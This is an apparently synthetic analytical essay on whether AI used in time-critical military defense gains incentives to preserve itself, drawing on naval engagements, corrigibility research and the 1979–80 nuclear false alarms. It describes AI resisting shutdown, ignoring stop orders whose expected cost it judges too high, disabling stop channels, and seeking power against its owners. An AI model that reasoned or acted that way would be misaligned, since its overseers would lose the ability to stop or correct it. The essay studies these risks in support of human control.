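# Does Giving AI Time-Critical Defense Create Incentives for Self-Preservation?

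## Time-critical defense and what it means for a system to protect itself

Time-critical defense is defense against an attack that arrives in seconds or minutes, so that waiting for a human decision may mean losing. Ships face this problem with missiles, air-defense batteries with aircraft and rockets, and network operators with intrusions that spread faster than anyone can read the alerts. Militaries have responded by letting machines intercept attacks without asking a person each time and, in a few designs, strike back at the attacker. Such a defense is useful only if it is running when the attack comes. Its designers or commanders may therefore have a reason to keep it running, and so may the system itself if it can plan. That reason may persist even when a person with the authority to switch the system off wants to do so.

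The destroyer USS Gravely met such an attack in the Red Sea on January 30, 2024. The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, had been firing drones and missiles at merchant ships and warships there for months. Ziezulewicz (2024), in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, reported that one of their anti-ship missiles came within a nautical mile of the destroyer before its Phalanx gun shot the missile down. A destroyer also carries weapons with a much longer range, and the defense official who confirmed the episode would not explain why the gun was used. Phalanx is an automated, radar-guided cannon that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, says the Navy nicknamed it the "last line of defense." Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, reports that one type of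 Houthi cruise missile flies at around 1,100 kilometers an hour. At that speed, a missile covers the last mile in about five seconds.

Another destroyer, USS Carney, had slightly longer to respond to the ballistic missiles that the Houthis also fired. Its captain, Cmdr. Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that an engagement took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds." In that time, according to *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024), the crew had to determine whether the missile was inbound and whether they could reach it, and then make sure that no sailor was on deck.

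Nine seconds gives a trained crew time for some judgment, but less time or more missiles makes that harder. *Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right*, published in The National Interest, makes the standard argument that even an operator who only accepts the machine's recommendation slows the response, and that when several missiles are inbound, some of them supersonic, no human can process the information fast enough. The US Navy reached that conclusion decades ago, when it gave an autonomous mode to its close-in guns and to Aegis, the combat system that coordinates a warship's air defenses. An officer still decides whether to turn that mode on, but may do so hours ahead, based on a guess about what will be in the air that night.

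### How much control people keep

With a human in the loop, a system cannot act until a person approves. The American surface-to-air missile system Patriot works this way in its semi-automatic mode, according to a psychologist who first encountered it in the late 1970s and wrote about it for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017).

A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can intervene. Phalanx is the usual example. In automatic mode it searches, tracks, fires and checks whether it has killed the target, while the crew can stop it at any point. By the mid-2010s at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with a supervised mode like this. The weakness, according to an essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, is that in a fast engagement the supervisor cannot analyze everything the system is doing, and so will often step in too late.

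Full delegation also removes the supervisor. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* counts land and sea mines as extremely simple autonomous weapons. A mechanical trigger sets them off, and nobody has to be present. A navy that no longer wants a minefield has to send ships to clear it.

An essay in War on the Rocks suggests that it may be time to drop "in," "on" and "out" of the loop, because the words falsely imply that somebody is overseeing the weapon continuously. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that a person's position relative to a decision matters less than how, and how far, people keep control of the whole process. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield with interceptors in orbit, illustrates the problem. Its program manager, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more and more automation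 as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who report the remark in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, expect the system to match interceptors to missiles within seconds, with no time for a human decision on each shot. So "in the loop" may describe Golden Dome accurately in peacetime, but not during the kind of missile attack it is meant to stop.

A person in the loop can also approve the wrong target. On the night of December 21, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute at two American F/A-18 jets near the carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile struck. The other missile passed a plane-length or two behind its target. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Navy's investigation found that the ship's captain had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help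 him regain it. The system for telling friend from foe had been failing, as had the data link that ships and jets use to share their positions. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on watch did not know the friend-or-foe system was down.

Then a call came over a voice circuit: "Stop shooting at us." The shooting had taken about one minute, but the battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order the ship to hold fire. Other calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard.

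Fratricide, the military term for destroying one's own or allied forces by mistake, is the clearest reason someone must be able to stop a defensive weapon quickly. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) mentions the Gettysburg alongside three American F-15E jets that Kuwaiti air defenses shot down in March 2026.

### Interception and retaliation

All of these engagements were attempts at interception, meaning the destruction of an incoming object. Retaliation means striking whoever sent it. Handing that to a machine is a much larger step, because the system has to determine who attacked, what to hit in return and how hard, and an error may start a war. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, discuss this danger under the term automated self-defense. They think it could arise with existing technology, through opposing drones that draw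 each other into escalation or automated responses to cyberattacks.

The source of the urgency also differs. A missile a mile away has to be stopped before it hits. A country can in principle retaliate next week, but it may fear that its weapons, or the leaders able to order their use, will not survive until then. Kallenborn cites the view of some theorists that nuclear weapons are the ultimate defensive weapon because they ensure that a state can retaliate with overwhelming destruction. If so, the defense works only while the adversary believes that no first strike could disable it. Engineers who take this requirement seriously will want a system that keeps working after losing power, communications and its commanders. They will add those features to withstand an enemy, but the same features may hinder an owner who wants to shut the system down.

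### Fixed rules and learned agents

Most air defense systems in use follow fixed rules. Engineers specify in advance what counts as a threat (for example, an object above a certain speed, heading toward the ship, with no friendly reply to a radio challenge) and how the weapon responds. Such a system may be fast and very complicated, but it does not model its own future, and its program has no rule for responding to a sailor who tries to switch it off.

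Machine learning changes part of this. Engineers train a program on examples until it sorts new cases well enough, but it remains unreliable on cases the examples don't cover. In Kallenborn's example, a weapon that recognizes a tank on a sunny day may miss it in fog. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon was looking for such AI in September 2026. Identifying threats is a sorting task, and a program that only sorts, like a mine, has no incentive to stay switched on.

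An AI agent is a program that receives an objective, works out steps toward it and carries them out with the tools it has. Many current agents run on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) contrasts these with older models that could each do only one task, and notes that militaries can adapt them to their own uses. Militaries have begun to do so. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) covers one such product, along with persistent concerns about the power and governance of software agents. A commander still chooses among the options the tool offers, but may exercise little judgment with only seconds to decide.

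According to a well-known argument, a machine will resist shutdown because it cannot finish its task while it is off. This argument applies only to agents that can represent being switched off, connect that to their objective and act on it. Phalanx can do none of these things. Finding out whether a particular agent can do all three requires experiments.

Erskine and Miller would say that the worry about self-preservation is misplaced even for agents, because language models mimic deliberation and judgment but possess neither. They see the danger as leaders mistaking the imitation for real judgment and ceding decisions to it. That warning seems right, but it doesn't rule out the risk of self-preservation, because a program that only imitates planning can still carry out a plan if it has working access to a computer.

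### What counts as self-preservation

For this subject, a system preserves itself when something in its behavior, design or surroundings keeps it running where it would otherwise have stopped. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system has feelings or consciousness. When Robertson explained why he needed complete confidence in Carney's watch teams and equipment, he said that they had to "make sure that the ship is protecting itself," and nobody took him to mean that the ship was afraid.

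Shooting down an incoming missile fits that description and is uncontroversial. The hard case is an interruption by someone with the authority to order the system to hold fire, stand down or shut down. That order may be a mistake. A sailor who switched off Gravely's gun with five seconds left could have lost the ship. But the authority to stop a weapon includes the authority to stop it by mistake, and a system that obeys only the stop orders it considers correct has taken over a decision that belongs to the person giving them.

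A system can reason its way to resisting stop orders. For example, an agent assigned to guard a computer network might work out that it cannot do so while it is off, and start treating continued operation as an instrumental goal, one it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. This can happen without anyone asking for it, and the designers may not find out until they try to turn the agent off.

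Engineers can also build protection into a system directly by specifying backup power, automatic restart, safeguards against tampering, or instructions to keep operating if it loses contact with headquarters. Even a program with no goals will then resist interruption, including by its owners if they have lost the access they need to stop it.

The people who depend on a system may instead be the ones who protect it, even if the software does nothing unusual. A commander whose ships cannot survive ten minutes without automatic defense will put off repairs, skip tests and argue with orders to shut it down. This possibility is the least exotic and probably the easiest to overlook, because to the people involved it looks like ordinary military prudence.

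It helps to keep these apart because a remedy for one may not affect the others. Retraining a model, for example, does not give a commander another defense. An off switch is not a complete solution either. The ethical principles for AI that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020 already call for deactivation protocols, as Mishra and colleagues note, but a protocol is useful only if someone is able and willing to use it before the engagement ends.

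For any machine with this kind of authority, whether it is a nuclear warning network or a language model under test, we can therefore ask what came to protect its operation and which human check worked in the time available.

A mixture of ignorance and need seems to have kept a faulty system in action on the Gettysburg, where no machine resisted anyone. Word of the failures had not properly traveled up the chain of command, and the cruiser was in charge of air defense for a strike group facing Houthi drones and missiles. The Navy later discovered that the friend-or-foe problem extended well beyond that ship, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. No human check aboard the cruiser prevented either launch. The crew of the first jet survived because they saw the missile change course toward them and ejected, but their escape did not stop the ship from firing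 again.

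## The argument that a defending machine will guard its own operation, and the replies

No machine aboard the Gettysburg tried to keep itself running. The best-known argument that a more capable machine would do so comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who presented it at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had ended a talk there on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might be wishing he had discussed chess machines. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, replied that chess machines could be harmful too, because a powerful enough chess robot would try to stop people from unplugging it.

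Omohundro later extended the argument to weapons. His *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014) starts from the military and economic pressure to build autonomous systems and concludes that such machines will protect themselves. Some steps in this argument are much stronger than others.

### From missile defense to self-protection

Omohundro (2013) begins his argument with speed, which a person in the loop limits. In *Autonomous systems are imminent*, he says that the pressure to remove that person is strongest in military conflict, and gives missile defense and cyber warfare as examples. The engagements in the Red Sea support his view.

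Omohundro's next premise is that designers will want these systems to be approximately rational. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) asks readers to imagine designing the control system of Iron Dome, Israel's defense against rockets. The goal "Prevent incoming missiles from causing harm" is inadequate because it ignores the cost of interception. By his figures, an interception takes two missiles at $50,000 each, while the rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and be heading for an empty field. The system therefore has to weigh expected harm against cost. For example, if a rocket has a 2% chance of doing $3 million of damage, the expected harm is $60,000, which is less than the $100,000 cost of intercepting it. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm is $300,000 and the interception is worth its cost.

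Economists describe such trade-offs with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. A rational system picks the action with the highest expected utility. If no utility function fits a system's choices, the system will sometimes work against itself, like a traveler who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles. Designers of a missile defense will try hard to remove such inconsistencies because lives depend on the system.

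Omohundro's formula for a fully rational action covers every sequence of observations and actions up to some final moment. With ten possible observations, ten possible actions and ten time steps, calculating it directly takes about 10^21 computational steps, so real systems must approximate. He expects the approximations to improve as computing power grows, from fixed responses through learning to deliberation and self-improvement.

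The last premise is that a system can't achieve most goals while switched off. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives his chess robot a utility function that rewards only winning games. A future in which it is unplugged scores very low, so preventing that becomes a subgoal. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, permanently stopping the roboticist becomes another subgoal, because the utility function doesn't penalize murder. The same reasoning favors making backup copies, spreading to several locations and defending against hackers. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and says systems will act on them "unless something explicitly contradicts them."

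I think the weak point is the move from the second premise to the last.

Iron Dome's control system chooses between firing at a rocket and holding fire. Optimizing that choice will not lead it to guard its own power supply, because neither action affects the supply. The chess robot is different because Omohundro gives it a model of the world that includes plugs and roboticists, along with some means of acting on them. Designers have little reason to add these capabilities for speed alone, but they do have a reason when the system may come under enemy fire, because a battery that moves to avoid being destroyed needs some representation of threats to itself.

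Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a complication involving retaliation. A system might deliberately adopt a preference for harming whoever attacks it, even when doing so leaves it worse off. Opponents who can see this preference have a reason not to attack. But the threat won't deter them if someone can delete the preference at the last moment, so whoever installs it has a reason to make it hard to remove.

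### Competition can do the same work

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the machines are rational. He expects companies and militaries to try many variants of AI agents, copy the ones that perform best and drop the rest. An agent with looser constraints has more options, so it will sometimes outperform a stricter one. Some agents may persuade their overseers that an accessible off switch makes the agents less reliable. Others may become so entangled with power grids or financial systems that turning them off would be too disruptive. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning that their behavior helps them spread at the expense of others, as a parasite's does, even if they have no selfish intentions.

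Suppose a navy tests ten versions of a network-defense program, and the versions that pause when they receive an unusual order lose more exercises. The navy copies the other versions. After a few rounds, without anyone having asked for it, the navy has software that rarely pauses.

But selection favors whatever buyers measure. A navy whose cruiser has just shot down one of its own jets may well test whether systems stop when told, and reject those that don't. The argument also depends on many generations of systems. Software can go through them quickly, but a missile battery may serve for decades, so Hendrycks's mechanism fits cyber defense much better than it fits guns and interceptors.

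### Arkin's expendable robot

Arkin, whose talk Omohundro was answering, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the fact that robots are machines. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that robots could eventually behave better in battle than soldiers, and his first reason is that they need not protect themselves. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot out of fear. A robot does not need self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all," and its commander can sacrifice it without reservation, so it can hold fire until it has determined whether the figure is armed.

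Arkin also argues that robots need not feel anger or panic, and that they may be able to combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. They might also avoid scenario fulfillment, the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin compares robots' conduct with that of real soldiers, citing a 2006 US military survey in Iraq in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants and fewer than half said they would report a colleague's unethical behavior. He does not expect robots to be perfect, and he lists reliably telling combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems.

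Arkin and Omohundro are partly discussing different things, since Arkin describes a drive that designers can leave out and Omohundro describes one that may appear anyway. A robot without programmed fear could still work out that it cannot finish its patrol if somebody destroys it. It would take a stronger objective, such as avoiding wrongful killing, to restrain it, and Omohundro's own condition allows for that.

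Arkin's case has a bigger problem in time-critical defense. His robot risks only itself by waiting, but the gun on the Gravely was defending a crew from a missile. If it had held fire because of uncertainty, the sailors would have borne the risk. A commander cannot treat such a machine as expendable until the attack is over.

Arkin has also described robots that do defend themselves. In an earlier paper, *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, he and Moshkina describe an autonomous robot as one that makes its own decisions about lethal force, either in support of a mission or "for the robot's own self-preservation." They were setting out categories for research that included an opinion survey, and they deliberately took no position on whether such force is appropriate. A commander might still want a sentry robot that defends itself, because one that anyone can walk up to and disable is of little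 use. But the robot would then need some way to recognize the people who are entitled to disable it.

### When obeying a stop order looks like a mistake

A little arithmetic shows how that need can produce disobedience. The numbers are illustrative.

Suppose that a stop order reaches an air-defense system during an attack. With probability g the order is genuine, and otherwise an enemy has forged it. If the system obeys a forged order, the attack gets through, at a cost of A. If it ignores a genuine order, the cost is D, perhaps because it goes on to shoot down a friendly aircraft. On average, obeying costs (1 − g)A and ignoring costs gD. Obeying is better only if

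g > A / (A + D).

With A = 100 and D = 1, the system should obey only if the order is more than about 99% likely to be genuine. If the order is 95% likely to be genuine, the expected loss is 5 from obeying it and 0.95 from ignoring it, so the system would ignore it.

In this calculation, A is damage to a ship or a city, and no term refers to the machine's own existence. A loyal officer who accepted the same numbers would also ignore the order. *SurvAIval* (2026), which concerns AI agents whose tasks can lead to their own shutdown, likewise attributes the incentive to the objective rather than to a survival instinct.

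The result is very sensitive to the costs:

| Situation | A | D | Obey if the chance that the order is genuine exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| System answers only for the next hour | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Ignoring a genuine order is as bad as letting the attack through | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Ignoring a genuine order may start a war | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The second row assumes that the original 100 units of expected damage were spread evenly over a hundred hours. A system responsible for a single hour has much less to lose by stopping. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how people can halt AI agents, makes the related point, in discussing theorems on shutdown, that patience helps make an agent useful but can also strengthen its incentive to interfere with a shutdown button. A short horizon does not reduce that incentive when all the expected damage lies in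 the next five seconds, as it did for the Gravely.

Authentication changes g but not the threshold. Suppose that half of all stop messages are forgeries, and that genuine messages always pass a cryptographic check. If one forgery in fifty also passes, a message that passes is about 98% likely to be genuine, and the system in the starting case still ignores it. If only one forgery in a thousand passes, the figure rises to 99.9% and the system obeys. Nuclear forces authenticate their orders partly because mistakes in either direction can do so much harm. The check also has to finish in time, and someone on a damaged ship may be unable to send a message that passes.

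D deserves the most scrutiny because designers have to choose it. Setting it at 1 implies that overriding an authorized person hardly matters. A more realistic value would include the harm of having a weapon that its owners cannot reliably stop. A machine with the starting numbers would probably have ignored the voice call that reached the Gettysburg. With D at 100, it would have stopped if it judged the call more likely real than fake.

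An enemy can also exploit the weighing. Flooding the channel with forged orders may not stop the system, but it can push g so low that the owners cannot stop it either. Designers could avoid the weighing by requiring the system to obey every order that passes the check. The owners would lose some battles to good forgeries, but the decision to stop would stay with people.

### The off-switch game

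A genuine stop order is usually a sign that somebody has noticed a problem, which the discussion so far has left out. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a model in which that information gives a machine a reason to leave its off switch working.

Their robot is considering an action but does not know how much the action is worth to the human it serves. It can act at once without consulting the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of zero. The robot has the same goal as the human and is unsure only about what that goal is.

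Suppose the robot can either fire at an unidentified aircraft or wait for a person to decide. The aircraft has an 80% chance of being hostile, in which case firing is worth 10, and a 20% chance of being friendly, in which case firing is worth −30. The expected value of firing at once is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. A person who knows which it is will allow the shot only if the aircraft is hostile, so the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot does better by waiting, even though firing at once also has a positive expected value.

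Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad. People make mistakes, however, and the paper also derives what happens then. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

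Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its value rises, and E[π′] is its average. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore does better to wait for the human when it is uncertain and the human judges well, but not when it is confident and the human's corrections are close to random. The paper's example of the second case is a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

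Time pressure can put a trained officer in much the same position as the toddler. An officer with two seconds to decide may approve nearly everything. If the officer approves 90% of shots whatever the target is, waiting is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, less than the 2 from firing at once. Even if the officer's judgment is perfect, waiting is worth only 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 when the answer arrives before the missile one time in five and the system otherwise holds fire.

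The original model leaves out delay, because an action is worth exactly as much after human approval as it is when taken immediately. As Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, this means that asking for human feedback carries no penalty, and Freedman and Gleave had earlier shown that the main results require this. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* also questions the assumption that the game lasts only one round, so that a robot loses no future opportunities by being off. Air defense violates both assumptions, because approval takes time and another missile may be on its way.

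Garber and colleagues focus mainly on what the machine and the person each know. A machine can always defer to a rational person who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. In between, the best policy may be to defer in some cases and act in others. In one of their examples, an assistant has to run some code to delete files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is installed, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. If the assistant always asks first, the average payoff is 1. If it runs the less risky kind of code immediately and asks only about the other kind, the average payoff rises to 1.75.

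Something similar could hold at sea, where the machine may have the better radar track while only an officer knows that a jet is due back at the carrier. The machine then has a reason to wait for the officer, but that reason disappears once the machine also has the flight schedule. Giving the person more information doesn't reliably fix this, because Garber and colleagues found cases in which a better-informed human leads the machine to defer less.

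Designers can't just make a weapon uncertain about what people want, either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. The makers of a missile defense will be tempted to risk overconfidence. They may also get the machine's model of human wishes wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) assumes that a first version will probably contain errors, and argues that the system should still remain open to human redirection.

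### Building a machine that accepts correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named this broader aim in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible system cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents have a default incentive to resist. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes what this involves besides allowing itself to be stopped. A corrigible agent also does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. On the Gettysburg, a corrigible system would have told the sailors on watch that its friend-or-foe equipment was down.

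Rewarding a machine for obeying stop orders does not solve the problem. If the reward is too small, the machine still does better by preventing the order. If it is too large, the machine does better by provoking one, which makes an air defense useless if it gets itself switched off during a raid. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that, under six conditions on its preferences and planning, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably act to prevent the pressing, while an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself.

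*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by ranking values instead of adding them together. Deference to people ranks first and the task last, with weights so far apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. In the stop-order calculation, this amounts to making D so large that A no longer matters. The machine then obeys even doubtful orders, so something else has to filter out forged ones before they reach it.

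Thorstad also examines a proposal to make agents indifferent to how long they run. Such an agent compares two courses of action only if they last equally long. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds, where they could collect coins and step on a button to prolong the game. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently but chose almost at random whether to prolong the game. Thorstad objects that this indifference lowers performance, because an agent that ran longer could often do more good.

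The objection is even stronger for a defensive system. Its owners want it to work hard to keep running when an enemy attacks it, but not to resist when they switch it off. A system that is indifferent to how long it runs would accept the owners' shutdown, but it would not work to survive the attack. It has to respond differently depending on who is stopping it, which brings back the problem of authentication.

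### Does self-preservation follow from having goals?

Several philosophers doubt that the incentive is as general as Omohundro suggests. His idea, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will adopt some of the same intermediate ones. Thorstad accepts that staying on helps with a wide range of goals considered one at a time. But an agent may have many goals, possibly including respect for what people want, and it doesn't follow that staying on serves the whole set. That conclusion requires premises about what the agent values and how much, and Thorstad finds that the usual arguments lack them.

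Thorstad illustrates the point with his dog. When it picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it than not, but if he tells the dog to drop it, the dog would rather drop it. A theorem about what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop may be of little use in predicting what it will do once somebody has. The request also changes what the agent believes, since people seldom ask for a shutdown without a reason.

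J. Dmitri Gallow objects, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports, that an agent with randomly chosen desires is only biased toward certain choices, not guaranteed to make them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly counts something as a convergent goal if an agent with a random utility function would probably favor it. Randomness stands in for our ignorance of what the agent wants. Designers of a weapon know more than that, because they choose its objective, which is likely to require continuous operation. In this respect a defensive system is a worse case than an agent picked at random.

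*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that intelligent agents must have one overriding goal, because biological intelligence is organized differently and language models learn from texts that express many different human goals and values. That is a fair description of a general-purpose model, but it fits less well once a military has trained the model further on a single task and scored it on how many attacks it repels.

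These objections weaken the claim that almost any capable machine will resist shutdown, but they don't affect the stop-order calculation. The calculation requires only a large A, a small D and some doubt about the order, and a machine that cares about people may set A very high. Thorstad's point about respecting human wishes still helps, because it is a reason to set D high too.

### Which machines the argument fits

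For an interceptor that follows fixed rules, Omohundro's premise about speed holds, and so does part of the premise about rationality if the rules weigh cost against damage. The last premise fails, as it does for Phalanx. But the interceptor's builders may have settled the stop-order question in advance by deciding whether it keeps firing after losing contact with the bridge. Their decision will then apply in every later attack, whatever the odds.

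An AI agent with a bounded task, such as defending one network until six in the morning, can satisfy all the premises. It may be able to foresee a shutdown and have the tools to prevent it. But it has little to gain by preventing it, since a shutdown at ten to six loses only ten minutes of defense. A stop order at the height of an intrusion is a harder case, because the agent may still be able to prevent most of the night's expected damage. Experiments have begun to measure whether current models resist in such cases.

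An open-ended assignment, such as keeping a country safe with no end date, is the worst case because A grows with every year the agent expects to serve. If A grows by 100 a year for thirty years and D is still 1, the threshold rises to 99.97%. Under such an assignment, an agent that expects to disagree with future stop orders may also do better by disabling the channel now than by ignoring each order as it arrives.

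Turchin and Denkenberger make the most extreme version of this argument in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*. They argue that an AI with unbounded goals, or with a subgoal of its own long-term existence, will seek power over its rivals and acquire the weapons to get it, even if its makers meant only to do good. They list the AI's owners as its first enemies, because the owners can turn it off. In this argument the AI takes on a military role to protect itself, which reverses the cases considered so far, where the military role came first. The chapter covers self-improving systems approaching superintelligence and sets aside robots run by narrower AI. Its argument is also open to Thorstad's objection, since it requires the pursuit of power to outweigh everything else the AI values.

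A commander can put a time limit on an open-ended assignment by making the machine's authority expire every few hours unless an officer renews it. But the defense will then also lapse if an enemy has killed the officers or cut them off, which a nuclear force has to plan for.

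## Launch on warning and the false alarms of 1979 to 1983

A nuclear force can also lose its weapons while its officers are alive and in contact. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in a concrete silo cannot move, and an enemy can locate it by satellite. If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 400 silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target, only 16 missiles survive on average. If the owner launches all 400 missiles before the warheads arrive, the warheads hit empty silos.

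Launch on warning is a readiness to fire nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. Strategists call the pressure behind it "use them or lose them." It comes from the owners' desire to keep their weapons usable and doesn't require a machine to have goals. Once an attack is on its way, the only way to avoid losing a missile in a silo is to fire it, and it can't be recalled after launch. Bombers are much easier to protect because their crews can take off, wait in the air and return if the warning was false.

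Launch on warning leaves very little time. Podvig (2002) argues in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the procedures for assessing a warning and deciding how to respond have to be "almost automatic," and that there may be no time to recognize a false alarm. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) write in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that officers could also count on the full warning system for only a short period, because missiles from submarines could destroy many of the radars and command posts early in an attack.

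### From detection to decision

A Soviet ICBM would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a submarine-launched missile less time, according to Hart and Goldwater. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive study of declassified records, lists how much warning each type of sensor gave. Infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine, gave 25 to 30 minutes. The main early-warning radars picked up ICBMs about 15 minutes before impact. An older radar system gave three to seven minutes' warning of missiles launched from submarines off the American coast.

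The president would have had only part of this time. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a memoir by Brzezinski's former aide Robert Gates. The rest would be needed to confirm the attack, reach the president and get an order to the missile crews. If submarines fired from close to the coast, the president might have no time to decide.

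American officers assessed warnings in conference calls among four command posts. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that ran the warning system, had its post inside a mountain in Colorado. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and ICBMs, had one in Nebraska. The other two were at the Pentagon and at its backup site in Maryland. Duty officers held a missile display conference to look at a doubtful signal. If the threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders. A missile attack conference would bring in the president, but Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had ever called one.

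### Exercise data in the live system, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Brzezinski's military assistant, Odom (1979), passed on the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. NORAD's staff did not immediately recognize the data as false and began the procedures for responding to a mass attack. The Pentagon's command center called a threat assessment conference.

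SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors. Within a minute, officers at both posts noticed inconsistencies that a real attack could not have produced. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. The direct data led the conference to judge the warning false in less than six minutes.

By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on increased alert.

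The National Security Archive recounts that software for testing NORAD's computers somehow fed its imaginary attack into the regular display, and that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Press reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape were mistaken. NORAD had seen the danger of running tests on the live system and asked for a separate computer, but the request was turned down for lack of funds, so the warning system had to stay in service during its own tests. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, NORAD afterwards got a separate test facility in Colorado Springs.

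### The failed chip, June 1980

Seven months later, on May 28, 1980, a hardware failure caused SAC's display to show 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the backup post's display to show 9,000. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the officers had taken no action because the display was so brief.

The failure on June 3 lasted much longer. At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, then soon 200. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes, SAC still ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. Six minutes after the first false reading, SAC's display showed 2,020 ICBMs. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, followed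 by 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed, which the officers there had good reason to doubt.

Hart and Goldwater concluded from interviews with Air Force personnel that all the command posts had recognized the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, the conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first reading. The Pentagon's duty officer had raised the call to a threat assessment conference, which the senators described as a way to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference set off its own precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. According to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the president's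 command plane had also taxied into position for takeoff before a senior officer told it to wait.

The phone call that woke Brzezinski may have come on this night. As Gates tells it, Odom called at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, called again to raise the number to 2,200, and called a third time to say that other systems showed no launches. Brzezinski had been about a minute away from phoning Carter. The National Security Archive's 2012 study places the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980, which seems more likely. The false readings began at about the right hour that night, and the readings of 2,020 and 200 add up to close to 2,200. A later Archive posting also quotes Odom as saying he listened to the June 3 conference call, which he found "eerie."

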